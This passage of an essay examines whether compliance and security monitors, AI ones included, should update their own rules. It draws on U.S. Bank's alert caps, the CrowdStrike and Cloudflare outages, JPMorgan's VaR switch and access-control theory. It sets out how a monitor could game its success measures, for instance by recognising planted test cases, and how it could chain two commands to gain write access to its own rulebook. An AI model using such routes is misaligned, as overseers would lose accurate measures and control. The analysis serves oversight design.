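The bank's memos usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank was capping the queries as well. The underlying problem was a shortage of investigators. The bank had only 25 to 30 for much of the period, and an employee had noted early on that staffing levels increasingly determined how many query alerts they worked, adding, "This is a risk item." A June 2013 report on wire transfers listed over 57,000 customers with alerts, possibly with some duplicates. The bank reviewed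 fewer than 100 of them.

Unlike the monitor in the example, U.S. Bank had good evidence of what it was missing. From 2007, its staff tested samples of transactions that fell just below the limits on several queries and that the bank would normally have ignored. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80% across four queries. A report records a suspicion, so this doesn't mean that half the transactions were criminal.

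Senior staff had known about the problem for years. In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff had tested 47 items less than 10% below the threshold, and that 17 had led to reports. (The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) The anti-money-laundering officer warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should be working more alerts, and asked for a meeting about staffing. Nobody answered, and the officer sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

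Members of the bank's tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012, the bank ended the testing instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the customers the testing found would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who proposed this argument admitted that it relied on a small sample, and fewer than half the customers in that sample had crossed the threshold.

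Somebody tuning a monitor in good faith might make the same argument, but it would be weak even with better data, because a customer who crosses the threshold eight months later has had eight more months to move money.

Another setting stopped the queries from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the last 90 days, no matter how suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. Some rule like this makes sense, because investigators don't want to open the same case repeatedly. But an account that has just led to a report probably deserves more attention than most, and this rule gave it less for three months. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The Department of Justice puts the number at up to 6,000.

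An independent check might have caught these problems earlier. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in 2008 that U.S. Bank had not properly validated SearchSpace. By 2010 the bank had done a validation, but the person who did it was also primarily responsible for the system. After that, and as late as 2013, the system's manager wrote the validations and asked a colleague to read and sign them, assuring the colleague that this did not mean validating anything. The manager expected the regulator to eventually demand an outside review, which would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, but told the colleague that the signature was enough "until we are forced to go there."

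A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota after joining in 2012. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but they chose the scores to reproduce the old limit of 500, and the system went on producing between 380 and 610 alerts a month. Someone checking the settings would have seen ordinary thresholds, and would have had to ask how staff chose them to discover the quota.

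### What the suppressed alerts contained

The bank later reviewed transactions from several six-month periods, which led to 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN links 1,528 of these reports to alert suppression. The others concerned high-risk customers and a money-transfer service that the bank had not monitored properly. Since the caps had lasted for years, the total number of missing reports must have been higher.

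The bank filed about one report for every 11 new alerts, far below the 50% found in the earlier testing. That testing covered only cases just below the limits of a few queries, while the later reviews covered a much wider range. The 50% figure is therefore good evidence that those limits were in the wrong place, but a poor estimate of how much of the ignored activity was suspicious. An outside consultant's samples also gave figures lower than 50%. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts below the query limits (38%) and 21 of 97 below the Security Blanket threshold (about 22%).

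The consultant also estimated, according to the Department of Justice, that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept the Security Blanket quota at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of reducing it to 500. If the lower quota applied for all 33 months, the bank avoided 16,500 alerts, and about 3.4% of them would have led to a report. The 5% rule in the example above would have made the same cut, which was one of the decisions in the government's case against the bank, even though the rule looks sensible on a settings page.

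That case ended in February 2018 with penalties of $185 million from FinCEN and $75 million from the OCC. FinCEN counted part of a separate payment by the parent company towards its penalty. It also noted that it had already told the industry that setting alert caps to fit staffing was reckless.

People chose all of these settings, including the higher thresholds in SearchSpace, so the case is evidence about a bad tuning target, not about machines going wrong on their own. The target was, in effect, the number of alerts a small team could handle. A self-tuning monitor given the same target would presumably reach similar settings, and could do so overnight instead of over five years.

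It is less clear whether automation would have made the rest of the story better or worse. U.S. Bank's employees noticed the problem, ran tests and wrote memos about it, and a monitor that only counts alerts would do none of this. On the other hand, the committee kept no minutes of its meetings on Security Blanket, and the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. A target written in software is harder to keep out of the records. But automation wouldn't change the bank's incentive, because the bank would still pay for investigators while much of the harm from missed crime fell on other people.

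### New York's attempt to ban this kind of tuning

In December 2015, more than two years before the U.S. Bank settlement, New York's financial regulator proposed making such tuning illegal. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Proposes New AML Sanctions Programs and Annual Cert* (2015) quotes the draft, which barred an institution from changing its monitoring program "to avoid or minimize filing suspicious activity reports" or because it lacked the resources to review the alerts.

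The final version came out in June 2016 as Part 504 of the state's banking regulations. A marked-up copy of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows the ban crossed out and a duty to keep records in its place. If an institution has identified areas, systems or processes that need material improvement, it must document them and the repairs it has planned or started, and the regulator can inspect those documents.

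The New York Department of Financial Services regulations, as codified in March 2024, had the same wording and no ban. The rule also requires the board or senior officers to certify compliance every year. Perficient's *Part 504 Compliance Deadline Fast Approaching for BFSI Firms in New York* (2026), an article by a consultancy, confirms that the certification is still due by 15 April, even if an institution is still fixing deficiencies.

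The U.S. Bank case shows the appeal of the original ban. A bank with more alerts than it could review would have had to hire investigators or build better detection rules instead of monitoring less. The ban would also have given compliance officers a simple reason to refuse a manager who wanted fewer alerts. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Proposes to Require Chief Compliance Officers to Certify Effectiveness of AML* (2015), a law firm's briefing, connects the proposal to earlier cases in which regulators accused institutions of weakening their monitoring to reduce their workload.

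But WilmerHale also pointed out that other institutions tune their systems because they get so many false positives, and that tuning always carries some risk of missing a real case. After the final rule appeared, WilmerHale (2016) argued that the ban would have prevented these adjustments too. The Electronic Transactions Association's *Letter to New York Department of Financial Services re Proposed Rules* (2016), from a trade body for payment companies, objected more broadly that the proposal might restrict firms from changing their programs as their risks changed.

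WilmerHale's reading seems a little too broad, since the draft prohibited changes made for particular reasons, and "these alerts are nearly all false" is a different reason from "we have nobody to review them". But the two are hard to separate in practice, because false alerts are a problem largely when somebody has to spend time on them. A bank with unlimited investigators would have much less need to tune anything. A bank with a bad reason can also record a better one, as U.S. Bank did when it ended its testing.

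Requiring documentation mostly avoids this argument about motives. The bank can adjust its thresholds, but it has to leave a record for inspectors. Other parts of Part 504 make that record more useful by requiring an institution, where applicable, to document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test the program before and after launch, and keep analysing whether the thresholds are still relevant. Its policies must also ensure that changes are controlled, reported and audited, and it must fund the program well enough to comply. A bank that raised its thresholds just to suit a small team could therefore break the rule even without the ban.

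The weak point is the word "identified". A bank only has to document the weaknesses it has found, and an easy way to find fewer is to stop looking. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests kept turning up the same weakness until the bank ended them. Part 504 requires continuing analysis of thresholds but doesn't mention below-threshold testing, so a bank might claim to comply by studying only the alerts it already gets, which is where selective feedback comes from. (Neither version would have applied to U.S. Bank itself, because Part 504 does not cover banks with a federal charter.)

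A better rule might judge a change by its results and ignore the reasons for it. Before raising a threshold, and regularly afterwards, a bank would review a random sample of the cases that the change removes and record the results. If 2% of them were reportable, the bank could reasonably argue that its investigators' time is better spent elsewhere, but that would be hard to argue at 50%, whatever reason the bank had recorded for the change. Sampling uses some of the time that tuning was supposed to save, but reviewing a few hundred cases takes about as long whether the bank has dropped 3,000 alerts or 300,000. The rule would also work for a monitor that tunes itself, where the only reason to examine is the target that someone set for it.

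## The argument that monitors must update themselves to keep up

Reviewing a sample of what each change removes takes time, and the main argument for self-updating monitors is that firms no longer have that time. It has four premises:

1. Threats and markets change faster than people can approve new rules.
2. Harm gets through while everyone waits for approval.
3. Human approval adds little, because reviewers wave most changes through.
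4. Automatic tests can catch the bad changes instead.

If threats move fast and delay does harm, waiting is expensive. If reviewers catch little that the tests miss, waiting also achieves almost nothing. A rough formula puts the two sides together:

- L is the harm per hour that gets through under the old rule.
- T is the number of hours that approval takes.
- q is the chance that a change is bad even though it passed the automatic tests.
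- r is the chance that a reviewer would catch a bad change.
- B is the damage that a bad change does before somebody reverses it.

Skipping approval saves L·T and gives up q·r·B, the damage that review would have prevented. It makes sense when

L·T > q·r·B

Suppose a new kind of fraud costs a bank's customers £1,000 an hour and approving a new rule takes a day, so waiting costs £24,000. Suppose also that 1% of tested changes are bad and the reviewer catches half of them. If a bad change does £1 million of damage, a review prevents £5,000 of damage on average, so the bank should skip it. If a bad change does £100 million of damage, a review prevents £500,000 on average, so the bank should wait. None of the argument's four premises is about how much damage a bad change does, even though that probably varies more than anything else in the formula.

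### Faster attacks, familiar methods

Rahul Chandel, an engineer, argues from experience in Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*. Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second, including compliance alerts, across 47 markets. Every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements stopped the whole operation for several weeks. (The FCA, too, has remarked that approvals can be too slow.)

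But how often a rule needs updating depends on how quickly the right rule changes, not on how many decisions the monitor makes. A speed camera can check a million cars against the same limit, and a monitor could check two million messages a second against a rule that somebody approved last year.

Market conditions sometimes change quickly. In March 2020, Citigroup's staff had an understandable reason to loosen their limit on price moves, because a control designed for calm markets would have kept suspending ordinary trades.

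Network security has better evidence of speed. An intruder usually starts with one computer and then looks for a way into others. The security company CrowdStrike found that this second step took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The figures appear in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017.

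AI is now making attackers even faster. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap AI models. These frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they learn from their failures immediately.

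The NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because a monitor's rule that catches logins with stolen passwords doesn't become obsolete when an attacker logs in ten times faster.

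MalwareTech goes further and doubts that AI explains the speed. Intruders were getting faster before ChatGPT existed, and in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. The essay's claim that few attackers had adopted generative AI now looks weaker. The essay appeared in September 2026, the month when the NCSC says the marked rise began, and the agency has since published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Still, for more than 20 years defenders have faced attacks too fast for any committee to respond to.

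The premise works better as a claim about volume. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, noted in remarks prepared for 3 November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A monitor that recognises attacks by their exact code may need a separate rule for each vulnerability, even for a type that programmers have known about for decades. So even if attack methods change slowly, the monitor may need new rules faster than people can approve them.

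### Slow responses and slow rule changes

Much of the delay that lets harm through comes after a monitor has applied its existing rules correctly. MalwareTech describes how one team checks an alert, which becomes an "incident" and then waits while other departments discuss what to do. This can take days. An intruder who needs 29 minutes will finish before a 30-minute repair does, even if the monitor raised its alert within a millisecond.

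The essay's example is a program that steals passwords from a computer's memory. Security tools usually detect this, and ordinary work rarely triggers the alert. MalwareTech therefore recommends immediately cutting the computer off from the network and locking the account, because staff can reconnect a computer later but "can't un-ransom a network." Almost every such tool can already do both without AI or a rule change. In the blocking rule, p is high, C is low and d is close to 1.

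In other cases the old rule does miss the attack, as with the bank's new fraud. Approval time then matters, but the bank can shorten it. An on-call reviewer who decides within an hour would cut the cost of waiting from £24,000 to £1,000, which is less than the £5,000 the review is worth. The cost of delay is therefore as good a reason to pay someone to work nights as to remove the reviewer.

The British government wants more automation than this. Computer Weekly reports that its planned "Cyber Shield" would use AI agents to find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person to step in.

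### What human approval is worth

The earlier cases, such as Citigroup's unread warnings and the signatures on U.S. Bank's validations, give plenty of support to the claim that approval adds little. AI agents could make approval even less useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's warning that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

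People may also stop checking because a machine has already checked, which psychologists call automation bias. Something similar can happen to a whole company. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", its automatic checker, according to a company review quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. A reviewer who approves a change because it passed the tests adds no check of their own, so r is close to zero for the mistakes that the tests miss.

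A high approval rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches bad changes. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proposed changes are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves the other 98%. A reviewer who rejects 20 changes at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only 0.4 of the bad ones, or 2%. A firm could test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately bad changes to the queue and counting how many get through.

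If r is low, the firm could also try to raise it. A reviewer who gets 500 changes a day with a one-line summary of each will probably approve nearly all of them. If the same reviewer got five a week, each with a list of the past cases that the new rule would decide differently, they would have a fair chance of noticing a bad one. The second system is slower and costs more, but a reviewer's poor performance under the first is weak evidence of how they would do under the second.

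Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave another reason to keep people involved, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's tool often gets no such signal. The defender's tool also acts on the live systems it is meant to protect, where a bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it, and that AI defence is not yet ready to be relied on. His agency is building Cyber Shield, so his caution is hard to dismiss as hostility to automation.

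However, a manager can be responsible for an employee's decisions without approving each one, and could presumably be responsible for a monitor's changes in the same way. Chismon's point about missing signals is harder to answer, because without a signal showing whether its last change worked, a monitor has little basis for choosing the next one.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

The case for automatic tests would be stronger if two of the best-known security companies hadn't recently sent out updates that got past theirs.

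CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers, looks for attacks and can block them. To keep up with attackers, the company sends it new detection rules without waiting for a new version of the software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines two new rules for spotting attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange data.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the software never had to look at it. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

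The company had tested this type of rule by hand and automatically, put it through a stress test, and released several earlier rules without trouble. But several layers of testing depended on the mistaken assumption that the software would supply 21 items. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the twenty-first field, and the Content Validator passed the new rules because it was built on the same assumption.

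CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It did not release the new rules in stages. Any online Windows machine running a recent version could receive them immediately, and the rule update crashed millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that repairs were manual at first, that automated repair techniques arrived three days later, and that about 99% of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. A firm that calls its changes "reversible" may be considering only how quickly it can withdraw a rule, and not how long it would take to repair the damage.

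### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them keep out unwanted bots. A machine-learning model scores each visit for how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and the system sent each version to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) said frequent, rapid updates were critical because attackers change their tactics quickly, which is roughly the argument's first premise.

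At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed some database permissions for unrelated reasons. The change gave the query access to a second copy of the same information, so it began listing traits twice. The file normally had about 60 traits, and the traffic software had room for 200. The new file had more than 200, so the software crashed when loading it.

The limit of 200 was a check of sorts, but it failed badly. The software could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. Instead, visitors to many websites got error pages from 11:28.

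An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but people took much longer to understand it. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic updates, and by 14:30 they had put an old file back by hand. Everything was working again by 17:06.

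Some customers used an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every visit a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. A monitor that keeps running and enforces the wrong thing may do less damage per hour than one that crashes, but its failure is easier to miss.

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, which affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that this outage also followed an almost instant worldwide configuration change, and that the company then planned to release such changes in stages and reverse them automatically if something went wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. During that work, an attempt to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one had caused an outage on 20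 February (Cloudflare, 2026).

### What the two failures say about testing

No machine decided what the rule should be in either case. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the new detection rules. A fixed query generated Cloudflare's file, and the duplicate entries in it did not come from a decision about how to catch more bots. Cloudflare's system had change authority over the file, since each version went live without anyone's approval, but it made no judgment about what belonged in the file.

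A rule that a machine chooses is a different case. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system called Argos, in which language models write rules for spotting unusual patterns in data over time. The failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are poor evidence about whether such a system would choose rules well, but much better evidence about how quickly a person or machine should release a change to everyone.

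These incidents don't much support requiring human approval either. A second engineer reading CrowdStrike's rule probably wouldn't have counted the fields. Cloudflare's system makes a file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, which is more than people could sensibly approve. People can approve the query that makes the files, but the query hadn't changed on 18 November.

Both companies could have limited the damage by releasing the change gradually. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly a hundredth as many. For the bank in the earlier example, a similar trial would turn a £100 million mistake into a £1 million one, and the extra hour of fraud would cost £1,000. The review would then be worth £5,000 again, and skipping it would make sense. So tests combined with gradual release can replace much human approval, provided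 the early stages reveal the mistake.

People notice crashes within minutes, but they usually take longer to notice missed breaches. The stages that CrowdStrike added after the failure are meant to limit problems such as crashes, surges in false positives and poor performance. A rule that stopped catching one type of attack would cause none of these. It would produce fewer alerts, which were mistaken for efficiency at U.S. Bank. B also keeps growing until someone notices the missed breaches, which can take years, as it did at the FCA's Firm B.

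### Laws that update themselves

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett extended the argument from monitors to the law itself. In *Self-Driving Laws* (2016), they imagined lawmakers setting a general goal and machines turning it into precise instructions for each situation. For example, the law might require only safe driving, and a machine would give each driver a speed limit that suited the road, the weather and the driver's experience. The limit would change with conditions, without another vote by lawmakers.

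A self-updating law is attractive because it could be both precise and flexible. A fixed speed limit of 60 is too high in fog and perhaps too low on an empty road in June, while a vague duty to "drive safely" leaves drivers guessing.

The opposing view is that people should set the rules and machines should only carry them out quickly. Chandel's article in Communications of the ACM calls for systems that interpret changing policies "without human mediation", which seems to conflict with this view. But a reader objected, and a reply under the article, evidently from Chandel, said that people would define the rules, AI would execute them, and anything high-stakes would go to a person. It added that the point was never to let AI govern itself.

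That compromise is less safe than it sounds, because executing a rule involves further choices. Even the programmers who automated an ordinary speed limit had to decide how to count offences. If lawmakers specify only the goal, even more choices are left to the machine. For example, if lawmakers don't decide how many minutes of extra travel are worth one fewer injury, whoever writes the software will have to.

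Speed limits are also an unusually favorable example for Casey and Niblett. A crash is visible whether or not the driver got a ticket, so a machine that sets the limits too high will eventually get data on the resulting crashes. A self-updating money-laundering monitor would have the selective-feedback problem and might stop getting data on its mistakes.

### Temporary action, tuning and rewriting

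The argument from speed best supports temporary action. Suppose the bank's monitor can't change its rules but can hold suspicious payments for a day, which stops 90% of the new fraud and causes £50 an hour of inconvenience. Waiting for approval then costs £150 an hour instead of £1,000, which adds up to £3,600 over the day. That is less than the £5,000 the review is worth, so the bank should hold the payments and review the permanent rule properly. Cloudflare's outage also supports temporary action, because a system that returned to the last good file when errors jumped might have saved most of the three hours between the automated test and the repair.

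The case for fast tuning is reasonable where mistakes show up soon and do little damage. Card fraud is a good candidate, since customers complain about both stolen money and blocked cards. Money laundering is a bad one, because no one complains when a bank misses it. For the same reason, it is usually safer to let a monitor lower its alert threshold quickly than to let it raise one, since reviewers will complain about extra alerts but not about missing ones.

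This argument does little to support letting monitors rewrite rules permanently. A week-long emergency needs only a week-long rule, and if an emergency lasts long enough to need a permanent rule, someone has time to review it. Citigroup's looser limit stayed in place after the emergency ended because nothing made it expire.

The exception is when new rules are needed faster than people can review them. If a thousand new holes a month each need a detection rule, temporary rules will pile up even in calm months. Reviewers might keep up by approving whole types of change in advance, but then they have to predict how a monitor will use that permission.

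## The argument that an enforcer should not write its own rules

The main argument against letting monitors rewrite their own rules is that a monitor could improve its measured results by changing the standard. This is also part of why it is hard to predict how a monitor would use the permission. On this view, a monitor is useful only if somebody sets its standard independently of its results, so somebody else must hold the authority to change the rules.

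### Does the standard have to stay fixed?

A compliance monitor's success rate is weak evidence of compliance if the monitor sets the threshold that determines it. Similarly, parents would learn very little from a 95% exam pass rate if teachers could lower the pass mark after grading.

But a good standard can't be entirely independent of results. If a bank learns from its alerts that an account belongs to a supermarket, it should change how it treats that account's nightly cash deposits. Such a change is fine if it makes the detection rule fit the obligation better and suspect if it mainly improves the score, though the same change can do both.

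A monitor with a moving standard can also still be useful. The self-tuning bank monitor that dropped its two lowest bands still found 20 breaches a month, but the bank could no longer tell from the monitor's own figures how well it was performing. Investigators could measure this, however often the threshold changed, by regularly reviewing a random sample of all accounts, including those with no alert. A more accurate premise is therefore that there must be at least one measure of success that the monitor cannot change.

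How easily a monitor can flatter itself depends on what the firm measures:

| What the firm measures | How a monitor could improve it without doing a better job |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are right | Raise the threshold until only obvious cases are left |
| Number of breaches found | Count one long breach as a hundred, like some of the speeding programs |
| Time taken to close alerts | Drop the rules whose alerts are slow to investigate |
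| Losses that customers report | Block so many payments that fraud is nearly impossible |
| Share of planted test cases caught | Learn to recognise the test cases |

Using several measures at once helps, because raising the threshold improves one and worsens another. The problem remains, though, because a monitor can look for rule changes that improve every measure the firm happens to have.

### How JPMorgan halved its risk overnight

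People have changed a standard in this way when real money was at stake. The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to US bank regulators, describes the "London Whale" trades at JPMorgan Chase. The Chief Investment Office, the unit that made the trades, invested the bank's spare deposits. It had a limit on its value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only about 5 days in 100.

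In January 2012, the unit exceeded its limit for four days in a row and also pushed the whole bank over its limit. Its staff rushed through approval of a new VaR model instead of selling anything. The unit's own analyst had built the model after a request for lower numbers. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, dates the switch to 30 January. Measured risk fell by half that day and the breach disappeared.

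The traders then kept buying, and the portfolio's face value tripled in three months, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The new model showed none of the further breaches that the old one would have shown. The bank went back to the old model in May, and by December it had lost more than $6.2 billion.

The unit had an argument for the change. Losses should have exceeded the old VaR figure on about 5 days in 100, but they hadn't done so once in the previous year. If trading days were independent, a correct model would have only about a 1 in 370,000 chance of going 250 days without such a loss (0.95 to the power of 250). The old model may have been too cautious for the previous year's portfolio. But the unit was quickly building a different portfolio, and Senate investigators later found the old model much more accurate than its replacement. The people looking for errors in the old model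 had a reason to find those that overstated risk, and no reason to look for those that understated it.

One measure that the unit did not control gave a good warning. At the end of February, another team's model estimated that the unit could lose $6.3 billion over a very bad year. A senior risk manager in the unit called the result "garbage". So an independent measure is not enough if the people whose risk it measures can ignore it. This is the best reason to give somebody else the authority as well.

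JPMorgan's traders were changing a monitor used to oversee them, which is a more blatant conflict of interest than a monitor adjusting its own rules. But both kinds of change have the same effect on the reported figures.

### Separation of duties in the Clark–Wilson model

Accountants dealt with this problem long before computers, with a practice called separation of duties. In a well-run company, one person orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the invoice, so a clerk who invents an invoice needs help to get it paid.

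David Clark and David Wilson turned the practice into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security focused mostly on keeping people from reading secrets, while businesses cared more about stopping people from altering records improperly.

In their model, people can change important data only through a procedure that someone has certified, meaning judged to leave valid data valid. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and refuses everything else. Procedures record what they do in a log that they can add to but not erase. Separate checks confirm that the data is still consistent, for example that the accounts balance.

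The most important rule for monitors is that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it. Otherwise, a payroll clerk could certify a program that doubles the clerk's salary and then run it. Under the rule, the clerk would need an accomplice, which makes cheating harder but not impossible.

For Firm B's insider-dealing monitor, the protected data would include the detection rule, the value of X, any exceptions and the alert log. The monitor would run one procedure, which reads the trades and rules and adds alerts to the log. A compliance officer would certify each new version of the rules, and an engineer with no power to certify anything would install it using a second procedure. A regular check would compare the live rules with the version the officer approved.

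The monitor executes the rules, so it may not certify them, but it can still suggest a change, such as raising X from 5 to 7. In Clark and Wilson's model, a certified procedure must either turn unchecked input, such as text typed at a keyboard, into valid data or reject it. The firm can treat the monitor's suggestion the same way.

Separation of duties protects better against bad motives than against ignorance. It would not have prevented Firm B's actual fault, because an officer who certified the code without testing it would have approved the mistake too.

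Clark and Wilson's model also leaves room for automation. Suppose the officer certifies a procedure that recalculates X every night and installs the result. The monitor can run this procedure without breaking the rule, because the monitor didn't certify anything. The model therefore allows self-tuning, but it requires the officer to judge in advance every value of X that the procedure might produce. This is easy if the procedure applies a simple formula, but very hard if it retrains an AI model.

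Other designs can also separate duties. Nash and Poland examined a product that businesses widely used to protect financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty, but failed the Clark–Wilson rules. They also discussed "dynamic" separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what they have already done. In a compliance team of three, for example, anyone could propose or approve a change, but nobody could approve their own.

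### Can a monitor give itself permission?

Separation of duties fails if the monitor can indirectly gain permission to change the rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether anyone can check for this possibility in advance.

They represented permissions as a table. Each user or program has a row, each thing it might act on has a column, and the cells contain rights such as "read" or "write". Commands change the table. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a row or column. A right "leaks" if a command puts it in a cell that did not have it before.

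For example, suppose a monitor can read the rulebook but not write to it, and that it controls a helper program. The firm has two commands:

- **Assign:** if a program controls a helper and can read a file, the helper becomes the file's maintainer.
- **Cover:** if a program controls a helper that maintains a file, the program can write to that file.

| | Helper's rights over the rulebook | Monitor's rights over the rulebook |
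|---|---|---|
| At the start | None | Read |
| After Assign | Maintain | Read |
| After Cover | Maintain | Read, write |

Both commands have legitimate uses. Assign might let the helper tidy the rulebook's formatting, and Cover might let the monitor fill in when the helper crashes. Neither command alone would let the monitor write to the rulebook, but running Assign and then Cover lets the monitor change every rule it enforces.

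A careful person could spot this leak. But Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. They showed that a permission table can imitate any computer program. The rows represent places in the program's memory, the rights represent the symbols stored there, and the commands carry out the program's steps. Harrison and colleagues set up the table so that a particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every system whether a right can leak.

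The question is decidable for some restricted systems, such as those where each command performs only a single operation, as Assign and Cover do. For these systems, Harrison and colleagues proved a limit on the length of the shortest route to a leak. In the example, that limit is 49 commands before the one that leaks, so a computer can search for the route. They admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

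The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the table can't grow. The example has two programs, three things to act on (the programs count too) and four rights, which allows about 17 million possible tables (2 to the power of 24), few enough for a computer to check them all. With ten programs and ten files there would be 2 to the power of 800 tables. The question would still be decidable, but a simple search would never finish in practice. Some designs are much easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

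The theorem is about commands that alter permissions. A monitor that can only move X between 5 and 7 has no such command, so the theorem does not show that monitors should never change anything. It applies to people as much as to machines. If staff can create accounts and pass access to each other, there may be no way to work out who could end up with access to what.

Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers have to work with restricted or individual cases. For a monitor, this means a short list of permitted changes that somebody can check before launch, preferably none of which affect permissions. They also suggested leaving trusted people out of the check. A compliance officer can always give the monitor write access, so the check should test whether the monitor can get that access without the officer granting it.

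This check does not test whether the permitted changes are good. A monitor that cannot gain new rights could still set X to 1,000% if its existing rights allowed any value.

### Agencies that investigate and judge

Governments often let one body do several of these jobs, which may seem to undermine the whole argument. New York's financial regulator both wrote Part 504 and enforces it. According to *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, many US federal agencies also investigate people, charge them and then decide their cases. The accepted view that this is constitutional comes largely from the Supreme Court's decision in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975).

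Wisconsin's medical board investigated whether Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and split fees. The board then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be judging charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an agency that both investigates and judges a case does not, "without more", violate due process.

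The case was about investigating and adjudicating, not writing rules. Wisconsin's legislature had defined the misconduct, although one of its definitions, "conduct unbecoming a person licensed to practice", left the board a lot to interpret. The nearest equivalent is a monitor that both detects and blocks breaches of rules that somebody else wrote. The decision gives little support to a monitor with the authority to change its rules.

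In a footnote more relevant to self-updating monitors, the Court said that letting decision-makers review their own earlier decisions "raises problems that are not present here". A monitor does roughly this when it judges whether its last rule change worked.

The board's powers also had limits. Larkin's lawyer could attend the investigative hearing, a suspension could last at most two consecutive three-month periods, and the board's actions were subject to review. Federal law generally bars employees who investigate a case from helping to decide it, but exempts the heads of the agency. The Court's ruling still allows judges to find an intolerable risk of unfairness in particular cases. *Accusers as Adjudicators* argues that the 2016 decision in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* raises doubts about one aspect of combining these functions.

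The Court also presumed that officials are honest and can judge a case fairly even after investigating it. A firm has no similar reason to trust software it hasn't tested.

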